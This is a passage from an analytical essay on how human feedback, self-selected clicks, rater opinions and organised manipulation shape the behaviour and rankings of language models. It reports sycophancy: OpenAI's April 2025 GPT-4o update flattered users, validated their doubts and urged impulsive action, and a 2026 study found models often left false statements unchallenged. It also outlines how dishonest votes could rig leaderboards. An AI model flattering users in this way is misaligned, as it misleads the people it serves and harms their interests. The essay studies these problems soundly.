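Neither study separates the raters' influence from the rest of the tuning, which usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and is then trained on preference data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each stage on small Llama and Qwen models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

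The example answers had a large effect on the opinions the model expressed. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an AI model, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points. The makers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions and were not trying to teach particular opinions.

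Training on preference data usually changed the models' opinions much less than training on example answers had. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular preference datasets, one of which consists of choices made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Opinions on abortion stayed roughly where the example answers had put them. One training method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most changes were well below that. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the raters had little chance to favour one opinion over another.

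To check this explanation, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly moved the model in either direction, because the training penalized drifting from the earlier version. A weaker penalty allowed more change. The same choices can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the answers available and the training method.

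In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to directly testing whether models take on the opinions in their training data. They used OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They built 11 training sets, raising the share of one group's majority answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three base models on each set.

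The models took on the mixture of opinions in their training data and exaggerated it. On reworded versions of the training questions, majorities in the data became larger in the models' answers, even when the researchers compared full probabilities rather than only the most likely answer. On questions the training had not covered, the model's lean followed the mixture while the group's share was between 30% and 70%, and changed little outside that range. Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data restored balance, but DPO on balanced data left the model near its old position.

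This is strong evidence that the opinions in training data can carry over into a model. But the training sets contained only survey answers on divisive questions, not raters' comparisons of chatbot replies. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data contain far fewer such disagreements, so a lopsided group of raters should usually have a weaker effect.

### Were the raters responsible?

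Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the people whose opinions best matched the answers of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. The resemblance is loose, because few of those contractors were American and OpenAI did not ask them about income or politics, so there is no evidence that they were wealthy or liberal. The researchers did not claim that their method had identified the raters, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

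Education is the best argument that raters influence models, because most of the contractors were highly educated, like the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched. Those models also stayed close to highly educated people on most topics, while their political match varied more. Graduates may prefer answers written the way a graduate would write them, and the models could pick up graduates' opinions along with the style. But Elle's reward models were closest to people with less schooling, so raters' education can't explain models' opinions in general unless those models' raters were quite different.

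The effect of raters' own opinions is hard to separate from the effect of their instructions, because everyone on a project usually gets the same instructions. A rule to treat controversial topics evenly would produce the lists of arguments that Tam found, whoever did the rating. Developers can also change political answers without raters. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) mentions system prompts (standing instructions to the model), classifiers that block some requests, and filters that change answers before users see them. A researcher who tests a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all of these.

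The text from the first stage of training also matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference remained when both kinds learned from identical preference data, so the raters could not have caused it. The researchers traced it to Gemma and Llama before any tuning.

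That doesn't explain OpenAI's shift very well. The base model, davinci, matched very conservative people and liberals about equally, so the lean in text-davinci-003 must have come from something later, or from different first-stage text that OpenAI did not disclose. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is also quite different from having a position on abortion.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the score ignores them. The tuned models in OpinionQA refused only 1% to 2% of the time, although their developers encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues, so the score may record opinions that the models would seldom offer in conversation. Tuning can also make a model more willing to express opinions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model to favour coastal sports teams and another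 to favour southern ones. They expected each to adopt the politics of its region, but the two gave similar answers. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion. The researchers suggest that the original model mostly denied having opinions and that the training taught it to express some. The training data had no political content, so these changes can't reflect anyone's politics in a simple way.

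The survey method can produce apparent differences between groups. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models had a substantial bias towards or against the option labelled A. Averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were split almost evenly, whatever the question, so the models seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. Santurkar and colleagues got the same results when they shuffled the options, but shuffling doesn't solve this problem.

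The earlier gun example shows why. The model that spread its probability evenly scored 0.83 for a divided group. Suppose a more united group, in which 70% choose "a great deal", 20% "a fair amount" and 10% "not too much". The even model scores only 0.63 for this group, while a model that always answers "a great deal" scores 0.87 for it and 0.67 for the divided group. If tuning makes a model more decisive, the ranking of groups can flip for that reason alone. But decisiveness doesn't determine which answers a model favors, and text-davinci-003 mostly favored those of liberals and moderates. The scoring method probably explains much of the pattern among base models, and perhaps the similar rankings that Elle found, but it leaves part of OpenAI's shift unexplained.

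From this evidence, I think the example answers and written instructions contributed more to that shift than the raters' private opinions did, but no published comparison of OpenAI's models can settle this because too many things changed between the models.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean experiment would train several copies of one base model and vary only who rates the answers. Two groups of raters would see the same prompts and candidate answers, follow the same instructions, and make the same number of comparisons. The researchers would screen and pay both groups in the same way, and use the same aggregation rule, training method, and settings for every copy. They would test the models before and after training with free-form questions and multiple-choice questions in shuffled order, and count refusals separately.

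The researchers would also need to measure how much two models differ by chance, for example by splitting a single group in half at random, training a model on each half, and comparing the two. If models from two different groups differ no more than that, the researchers have found no effect of the raters. To compare the effect of raters with that of instructions, they could train four models, one for each combination of two groups and two sets of instructions. If changing the instructions affects the model's opinions more than changing the group does, a developer who wants different opinions from a model should consider revising the instructions before recruiting new raters.

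The researchers could run the experiment twice, once with the candidate answers a developer would normally use and once with pairs of answers that clearly disagree. The first run would measure how much raters' opinions affect the trained model in current practice, and the second how much they could affect it if developers gave raters a real choice.

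## Why does self-selected feedback mislead, however much of it there is?

If raters' opinions can affect a model, collecting feedback from many more people is only a partial safeguard. It reduces random error, but not the error that arises when the people who respond have different opinions from the people who don't. Companies can collect many judgements cheaply from users' clicks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a hundred pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once a week, OpenAI would get 5 million judgements a week, but these could still misrepresent the opinions of the users who pressed neither.

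### A formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for this error. Suppose that everybody in a population prefers either answer A or answer B. The error is the share of respondents who prefer A minus the share of the whole population who prefer it:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and preferring A. It is zero when the two are unrelated and positive when people who prefer A are more likely to respond. The middle term depends only on f, the fraction of the population that responds. It is 0 if everyone responds, 1 if half do, about 10 if 1% do and about 32 if 0.1% do, so a low response rate magnifies the error that any given correlation causes. The last term, σ, is the spread of opinion, measured as a standard deviation. For a choice between two answers,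 it is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split. It is zero when everyone agrees, so any sample then gives the right result.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not, provided that people's recorded answers are their real ones. Each person gets a 1 if they respond and a 0 if they don't. The respondents' average differs from everyone's average by the covariance between responding and opinion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the responding variable is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term.

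Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. From a large online survey, he estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the pollsters at about −0.005. His very rough guess was that all the polls of the final weeks together had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With an evenly split electorate, the size of the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The behaviour behind such a small correlation is hard to notice, since 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everybody else.

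To see how much such data are worth, compare them with a random sample of m people, whose typical error is σ/√m. If the two errors are equal, σ cancels and

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With f = 1% and ρ = 0.005, m is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or 404, so the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400 random ones. The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula, so in a country ten times as large, with the same response rate and correlation, 23 million answers would still be worth about 400. But the margin of error that pollsters usually report shrinks as the number of answers grows, and for 2.3 million it is less than a tenth of a point. More data can therefore make people more confident in a misleading estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

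Random samples avoid the problem because the correlation between whether people answer and what they would say is tiny, typically around one divided by the square root of the population, and it shrinks as the population grows. In a self-selected sample, the correlation depends on people's habits, such as how strongly they must feel before they click, and a larger population doesn't change those habits. Collecting more answers from the same kinds of people helps little. Meng calculated that if the correlation were 0.05, answers from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random answers.

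A developer can't calculate the correlation from the feedback, because it includes only people who responded. The correlation also differs from question to question. The same group of users could be a good guide to whether an answer is clear and a poor guide to whether it should mention God, even if both questions drew the same large number of clicks.

### A million users

The earlier example of a grieving person shows how large the error can get. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's million users are religious and all want the faith-based reply, A, while the other 90% all want the secular reply, B. The religious users care more about this question, so 5% of them give feedback, compared with 0.5% of the others.

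| | Users | Response rate | Responses | Share of users | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want A | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 10% | 53% |
| Want B | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 90% | 47% |

Answer A wins a majority of the responses, although nine in ten users want B. A reward model fitted to these responses would score A about 0.11 points higher than B, but one fitted to the preferences of all one million users would score A 2.2 points lower.

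Meng's formula gives the same error. The response rate f is 0.95%, which makes the middle term 10.2, and σ is 0.3 for a population split 10 to 90. The correlation is 0.139, and 0.139 × 10.2 × 0.3 is 0.43, the gap between 53% and 10%. These 9,500 responses are worth about half of one random answer, so the developer would do better on average by asking a single user chosen at random. If the chatbot had ten million users with the same habits, it would collect 95,000 responses and A would still get 53%.

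A higher response rate limits how much self-selection can distort the result. If the developer picked 2,000 users at random, about 200 of them would want A. If the developer then persuaded 1,000 of the 2,000 to answer, A would get only 20% of the replies even if all 200 replied. That is twice the true share, but B would still win easily.

### What weighting can repair

Weighting can completely correct the result in this example. Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of responses. That gives the religious users a weight of 10/52.6, or 0.19, and the others a weight of 90/47.4, or 1.9. The 5,000 responses for A then count as 950 and the 4,500 for B as 8,550, so A gets 10%, as it should.

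This works only if the developer knows which respondents are religious and what share of all users is religious, and most developers would not ask about religion. Suppose 30% of the 200,000 users under 30 are religious, compared with 5% of older users, and the developer knows only users' ages. With the same response rates, A gets 81% of the younger users' responses and 34% of the older users'. Weighting the two age groups to their true sizes lowers A's total from 53% to 44%, still far from the true 10%. If religion were unrelated to age, weighting by age would not change A's total.

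Even with the right groups, weighting works only if the respondents in each group resemble those who did not respond. Suppose only half the religious users want A, and the other half prefer the secular reply and never give feedback. All the religious responses would then favour A, and weighting would put support for A at 10% when the true figure is 5%.

Weighting can also make estimates less precise. If the groups' opinions on some other question are much the same, the 9,500 weighted responses give about as much information as 5,500 equally weighted ones, because a few thousand people's responses now get most of the weight. Meng adds that errors in the weights can do a lot of harm. When researchers estimate how likely each person was to respond and weight by the inverse, an estimate that is far too low gives that person an enormous weight.

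Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested ways to correct biased feedback about language models in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to click when dissatisfied. The plain average of the clicks missed the true share of satisfactory answers by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the bias was. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic and adjusted for response rates came within 4 to 13 points, but only when it had rough outside information about those rates. Without that information, similar models missed by 22 to 33 points.

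The example of the million users shows why such outside information is necessary. The developer sees 5,000 responses for A and 4,500 for B. The same counts would appear if 53% of users wanted A and every group responded at a rate of 0.95%. The developer can't distinguish these two cases from the counts alone and needs some independent knowledge of who responds, such as a small survey of randomly chosen users. Morandi and Viswanathan chose the biases in their simulation themselves, so their corrected figures may be better than a developer would achieve with real users.

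### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely measure how wrong a large sample is, because for most opinions nobody knows the true figure for the whole population. Covid-19 vaccination in the US was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a vaccine.

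| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to random samples of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

Both large surveys overstated vaccination. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was off by at least 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The small Axios–Ipsos survey was far more accurate, and its stated margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

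Invitations to both large surveys went out at random, so the bias came from whom the organisers could reach and who replied. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of households. The Facebook survey could reach only Facebook users, and its respondents were much better educated than the public. Its organisers weighted the results by age, gender and other factors, but not by education or ethnicity. After weighting, people without a college degree, who were less likely to have been vaccinated, were still under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points.

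Adding education to the weights would probably have helped but not solved the problem, since the Census Bureau weighted by both education and ethnicity and still overstated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and living in the countryside also mattered. When they weighted one of the Axios–Ipsos surveys by age and gender alone, much as Facebook's partners had done, it overstated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey from the same period overstated it by 11. Most of that gap therefore came from how people were recruited. Ipsos mailed random addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Small surveys weren't always accurate, though, as two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the researchers checked also missed the CDC's figure.

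Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They agreed that it overstated vaccination, but argued that its purpose was to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias cancels out of such comparisons. By early May the survey ranked the states in nearly the same order as the CDC. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people, far more than 10, to rank them as well that summer. Bradley and colleagues found a similar improvement in the rankings by May, but also that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so the bias had not stayed constant.

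This argument matters for AI feedback because developers mostly want to know which of two models or answers people prefer. If the people who click are 20 points too negative about every version, a developer can still tell which version is better. But the comparison fails when the two versions appeal differently to the people who click and to those who don't, as A and B do in the example of the million users. Developers should therefore trust clicks more for comparing versions on something everybody values, such as speed, than for choosing between styles that divide people.

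### Online panels

Researchers who want something better than clicks often turn to online panels such as Prolific, the source of PRISM's British and American samples. As Brick warned, quotas don't remove self-selection into the panel. In the example, if religious people of every age were ten times as likely as others to join, a sample with perfect age quotas would still give A 53%. Quotas do have one advantage over weighting, since they don't leave a researcher with three people who each count for a hundred.

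*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course taught by two survey researchers and a Prolific employee, compares crowdworking platforms to opt-in surveys because both recruit in much the same way. The studies it cites found that crowdworkers are younger and better educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone. Panel members are also practised at answering surveys, since platforms pay them to complete studies. A person who has rated hundreds of texts may read more attentively than most users, or may have learned to guess what researchers want.

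Pay also affects who takes part. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes Prolific as the standard way to recruit for academic studies and says these typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. At a workshop Dai organised in Berkeley in August 2026, participants were unsure how this affects who signs up. She thinks polls are still useful for broad judgements, such as whether the public is more negative about AI than experts are.

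Opt-in panels can still be useful. Eckman and colleagues' course includes a 2016 Pew comparison of samples against 20 benchmarks, in which average errors ranged from 5.8 to 8.1 points. Pew's own randomly recruited panel had an average error of 7.8, larger than that of several opt-in samples. Pew's later comparison clearly favoured random recruitment, so a panel's quality matters as well as its type. The make-up of an opt-in panel is also fairly well known, whereas a developer may know almost nothing about the people who click a feedback button.

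According to Eckman and colleagues, machine learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative raters. One reason is that datasets often have only about three judgements per item, spread over thousands of items, and three people can't represent a population. Developers can still make a correction across the whole dataset. For instance, if half the population belongs to a group that supplied only a third of the judgements, the developer can copy that group's judgements so that they count twice. This restores the balance but adds no new opinions, so if the few raters from that group were unusual, their unusual opinions count twice too.

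### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

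OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

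OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

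Self-selection could have contributed to this. People who enjoy praise may be more likely to press thumbs-up, while people who find it irritating may close the window without rating. OpenAI hasn't published who pressed the buttons, so outsiders can't estimate this effect. But its pre-release test also looked at usage patterns, which include people who never rate a response. OpenAI didn't say how it chose the test users or how much weight it gave each measure. Still, if self-selected clicks had been the only problem, the usage data should have shown some sign of trouble.

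In its first explanation, published a few days after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and reads that it is brilliant may sincerely press thumbs-up, then lose their savings a year later. The click accurately records that they liked the reply, but not whether it was good for them.

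Meng's formula doesn't cover this second kind of error, because it treats the recorded answers as correct. Suppose that 80% of all users would like a flattering reply when they read it, but only 30% would still approve of it a month later. If every user clicked, f would be 100% and the formula would give an error of zero, yet the result would be 50 points higher than the figure the developer wanted. A perfect random sample would have the same problem. Reinhart and Tibshirani made a similar objection to Bradley and colleagues' use of the formula, since survey answers can be wrong for reasons unrelated to who gives them.

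The evidence suggests that the meaning of a thumbs-up mattered more in this episode than who pressed it, and that OpenAI's decision to give the signal so much influence mattered too. A more representative group pressing the same button would probably not have prevented the problem. Sycophancy also has causes other than feedback buttons, and it has continued since. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put a false statement in requests for study material or research papers, and the seven models tested challenged it in only 65% of their replies.

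A developer could separate the two explanations by showing flattering and plain replies to a random sample of users, working hard to get most of them to answer, and asking for their opinion both immediately and a month later. If their immediate ratings favoured flattery as strongly as the ordinary clicks did, self-selection would not explain the preference. If they changed their minds after a month, the developer would need to ask for ratings later, regardless of which users it asked.

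## Can an organised group dominate feedback, and does random selection prevent it?

In the example of the million users, religious people supplied most of the clicks without any coordination, because they cared more about the question. Others may try to distort feedback deliberately, such as a company that wants its model to look better or a campaign that wants a chatbot to take its side. Inviting people at random makes this much harder, but the protection weakens as more people decline, and it doesn't cover the decisions a developer makes before inviting anyone.

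### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everybody in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. The temptation grows with the size of the group, because each person's contribution makes less difference.

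Olson concluded that small groups with concentrated interests tend to win against large groups whose members each have little at stake, unless the large group can offer its members some reward that other people don't get. Suppose a rule change would give five companies $2 million each and cost a million customers $20 each, and a campaign on either side costs $1 million. Any of the companies would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. The customers have twice as much at stake in total, and a campaign would cost them only $1 each if they all paid. But one customer's dollar hardly changes the outcome, and customers who pay nothing benefit just as much if the campaign succeeds, so the companies will probably campaign and the customers probably won't.

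Pressing a thumbs-up button takes only a few seconds, but one click hardly changes the model, and most users don't bother. An organised group therefore only has to overcome the lead among the people who click. Suppose 70% of a million users prefer the secular reply to the grieving person, 30% prefer the faith-based one, and 1% of each camp clicks. The secular reply leads by 400,000 users but by only 4,000 clicks. Slightly more than 4,000 people, or about 0.4% of users, can reverse the result if they all click. A smaller group can do it if each member opens several accounts.

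### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received a record of more than 22 million comments. An investigation by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N.Y. Attorney General*, 2021).

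Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on outside companies to create the appearance of public support for the repeal, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That campaign produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each, and many used the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A sponsor that pays to recruit real supporters may therefore get fake ones without knowing it.

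The industry's campaign fits Olson's argument, since a few companies had a lot of money at stake. The argument doesn't explain another 7.7 million of the fakes as well, because they apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student presumably used software, since nobody can type that many comments by hand. When each extra comment takes almost no effort or money, one determined person can submit as many as an industry, whatever the size of their stake.

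The comments may not have changed the decision, because the FCC's chairman already favoured the repeal. But anyone using them to gauge public opinion would have had to pick out the roughly 4 million real ones, and even those came from people who had chosen to write.

### Votes on AI leaderboards

Arena, the model-comparison site, is an obvious target because its rankings affect which models people choose and which companies investors fund. Several groups of researchers have estimated how many dishonest votes are needed to change the rankings.

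*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a leading model up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, and that moving one by up to four places rarely takes more than 5,000. Models with fewer votes are easier to move. The lowest-ranked model in the study needed 381 votes to climb four places, while the model in fifth place needed 3,127. A manipulator targeting one model has to go through many comparisons that don't include it, which gives the site's organisers a chance to notice the manipulation.

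*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 published Arena votes on 55 models and found that many models could rise two or three places even if dishonest votes made up less than 2% of the total. It also tested choosing questions that suit a model and entering extra models into the ranking. Each kind of manipulation could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and all of them combined by up to 45. Votes on pairs that don't include the favoured model can also help it, so watching for people who seek out one model is only a partial defence. Arena's main ranking now rests on millions of votes, so the same rise would take many more dishonest votes today.

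These figures describe what a manipulator could do with recorded votes, and are not evidence that anyone has done it on this scale. They also reflect how close the leading models are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order, even if nobody votes dishonestly.

A small group would usually have less effect on training than on a ranking. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers, A and B, and a group supplies 2% of all comparisons, always choosing A. Then A wins 51% of the time, and the reward model scores it only 0.04 points higher than B. The group would have more effect if it concentrated on one topic. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons but only 500 about abortion, 2,000 coordinated votes on abortion would outnumber the honest ones by four to one. Those votes could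 shift the model's position only if the candidate answers took different positions, and Bhatia and colleagues found that in ordinary preference data they mostly don't.

Large developers can gain an advantage without any dishonest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models and found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To test the effect, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That gap is within the margins of error, so a company that enters many versions and keeps the best score is partly selecting for luck. The researchers' simulations also show a gain, but the paper reports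 its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena also gave these companies more data. The researchers estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so it had mostly learned what Arena's voters like.

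Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. Arena's operators published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. If the account is broadly right, though, it is a good example of Olson's argument. The voters are numerous and unpaid, and they have little reason to check how the site uses their votes, while a handful of companies have a lot to gain from those details.

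### Raters who misstate their preferences

A single rater can also distort feedback by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with two invented raters. One cares only about clarity and the other only about warmth. The developer adds up how much each answer is worth to both raters and trains the model to give the answer with the higher total.

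| Answer | Clarity | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A wins. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like clarity, their reported value for A falls to 0 (0.5 − 0.5), A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

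A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misstating their preferences. Researchers have proved that two existing methods for raters with conflicting preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

They also proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, will in the worst case give the raters as a whole at most 1/k of the benefit they could have had, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is at most a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which shows that if no voter can ever gain by lying, the voting rule must either always follow one particular voter, ignoring everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, even when nobody likes either.

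The paper's method gives up a little strategyproofness to avoid this problem. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median of those estimates instead of the average. If five raters value warmth at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, both the median and the average are 0.5. If the first rater claims to value it at −100, the average falls to −19.5 and the median stays at 0.5. Under some extra assumptions, a rater can gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

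The theorem concerns the worst case, and a crowdworker who wants to finish a task has little reason to work out how to exaggerate. Using the median requires enough comparisons from every rater to estimate that person's preferences separately, while ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons. The median protects against a few liars but not against a group that makes up most of the raters. The researchers assume that the raters already represent the population, so the protection depends on how the developer recruited them.

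### Why random invitation blocks a campaign

Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's million users belong to an organised group that wants the model to favour one answer. If the developer collects feedback through a button, and all 10,000 click it along with 1% of the other users (9,900 people), the group supplies just over half of the feedback. If the developer instead asks 2,000 randomly chosen users for their opinion, about 20 of them will belong to the group. If all 20 respond along with half of the others, the group supplies about 2% of the responses.

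Under random selection, members of an organised group cannot choose to be asked. A passionate member is as likely to be invited as an indifferent one, and no member can respond more than once. To gain more influence, the group has to persuade more of the population, which is a legitimate way to change the result.

Random selection works only if the developer draws from a list of real people, each listed once. A group could open thousands of accounts, and a random draw from all accounts would then pick many of the group's. A list of postal addresses, like the one Pew uses, is much harder to pad.

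Quota samples from online panels don't provide the same protection as random selection, because members of an organised group could sign up and fill the places reserved for their age and gender.

### When most people decline

If everyone in an organised group accepts the invitation and other people accept at a rate a, the group's share of the sample can be up to 1/a times its share of the population. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the group can at most double its share. At 3%, the response rate of Pew's August 2026 survey, its share can be up to 33 times as large.

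Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss a policy question and make recommendations, have this problem. Two in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, so an organised group would have good reason to want seats. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. The ten assemblies studied had between 70 and 1,727 volunteers each, and half had fewer than 320.

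Suppose the organisers send 10,000 invitations and 3% of people outside an organised group accept. A group that makes up 1% of the population gets about 100 invitations. If all 100 accept, they make up a quarter of the volunteers and can expect ten seats on a panel of 40. A real group would probably do less well, since its leaders don't know who will get an invitation and would have to prepare every member in advance. If a fifth of its invited members accept, it can expect two or three seats, about six times its share of the population.

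Organisers correct some of the imbalance with quotas, such as a rule that a panel of 40 must have between 19 and 21 women. Graduates are more likely to volunteer, so quotas often cover education too. But quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 240 of 300 volunteers are graduates and a panel of 30 needs 15 graduates and 15 non-graduates, each graduate has a 6% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 25% chance.

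The older selection software made volunteers' chances much more unequal than the quotas required. It added people one at a time and focused on meeting the quotas, so some volunteers whose combinations of traits were hard to fit had almost no chance of selection. In the assembly with the most volunteers, an equal draw would have given each of them a 6.4% chance, but the least likely volunteer had at most 0.03%. Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that assembly to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, it gave the least likely volunteer between 26% and 65% of the chance an equal draw would have given. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

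The algorithm makes the draw fairer among people who volunteered, but it can't correct for those who ignored the invitation. A quota for people without a degree will be filled by those who wanted to take part, and members of an organised group are more likely to be among them. Organisers won't correct this unless they set a quota for the opinion itself. The most direct solution is to get more of the invited people to accept.

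### Influence before the sampling starts

A group can also press the developer to change the population from which the sample is drawn. In the earlier example of the chatbot that writes to tenants, a landlords' association could argue that only the product's users should be asked. Even a perfect random sample of users would then include hardly any tenants. Dai points out that "ChatGPT users" is a very particular definition of the public, and that the choice of whom to include also affects which concerns are considered.

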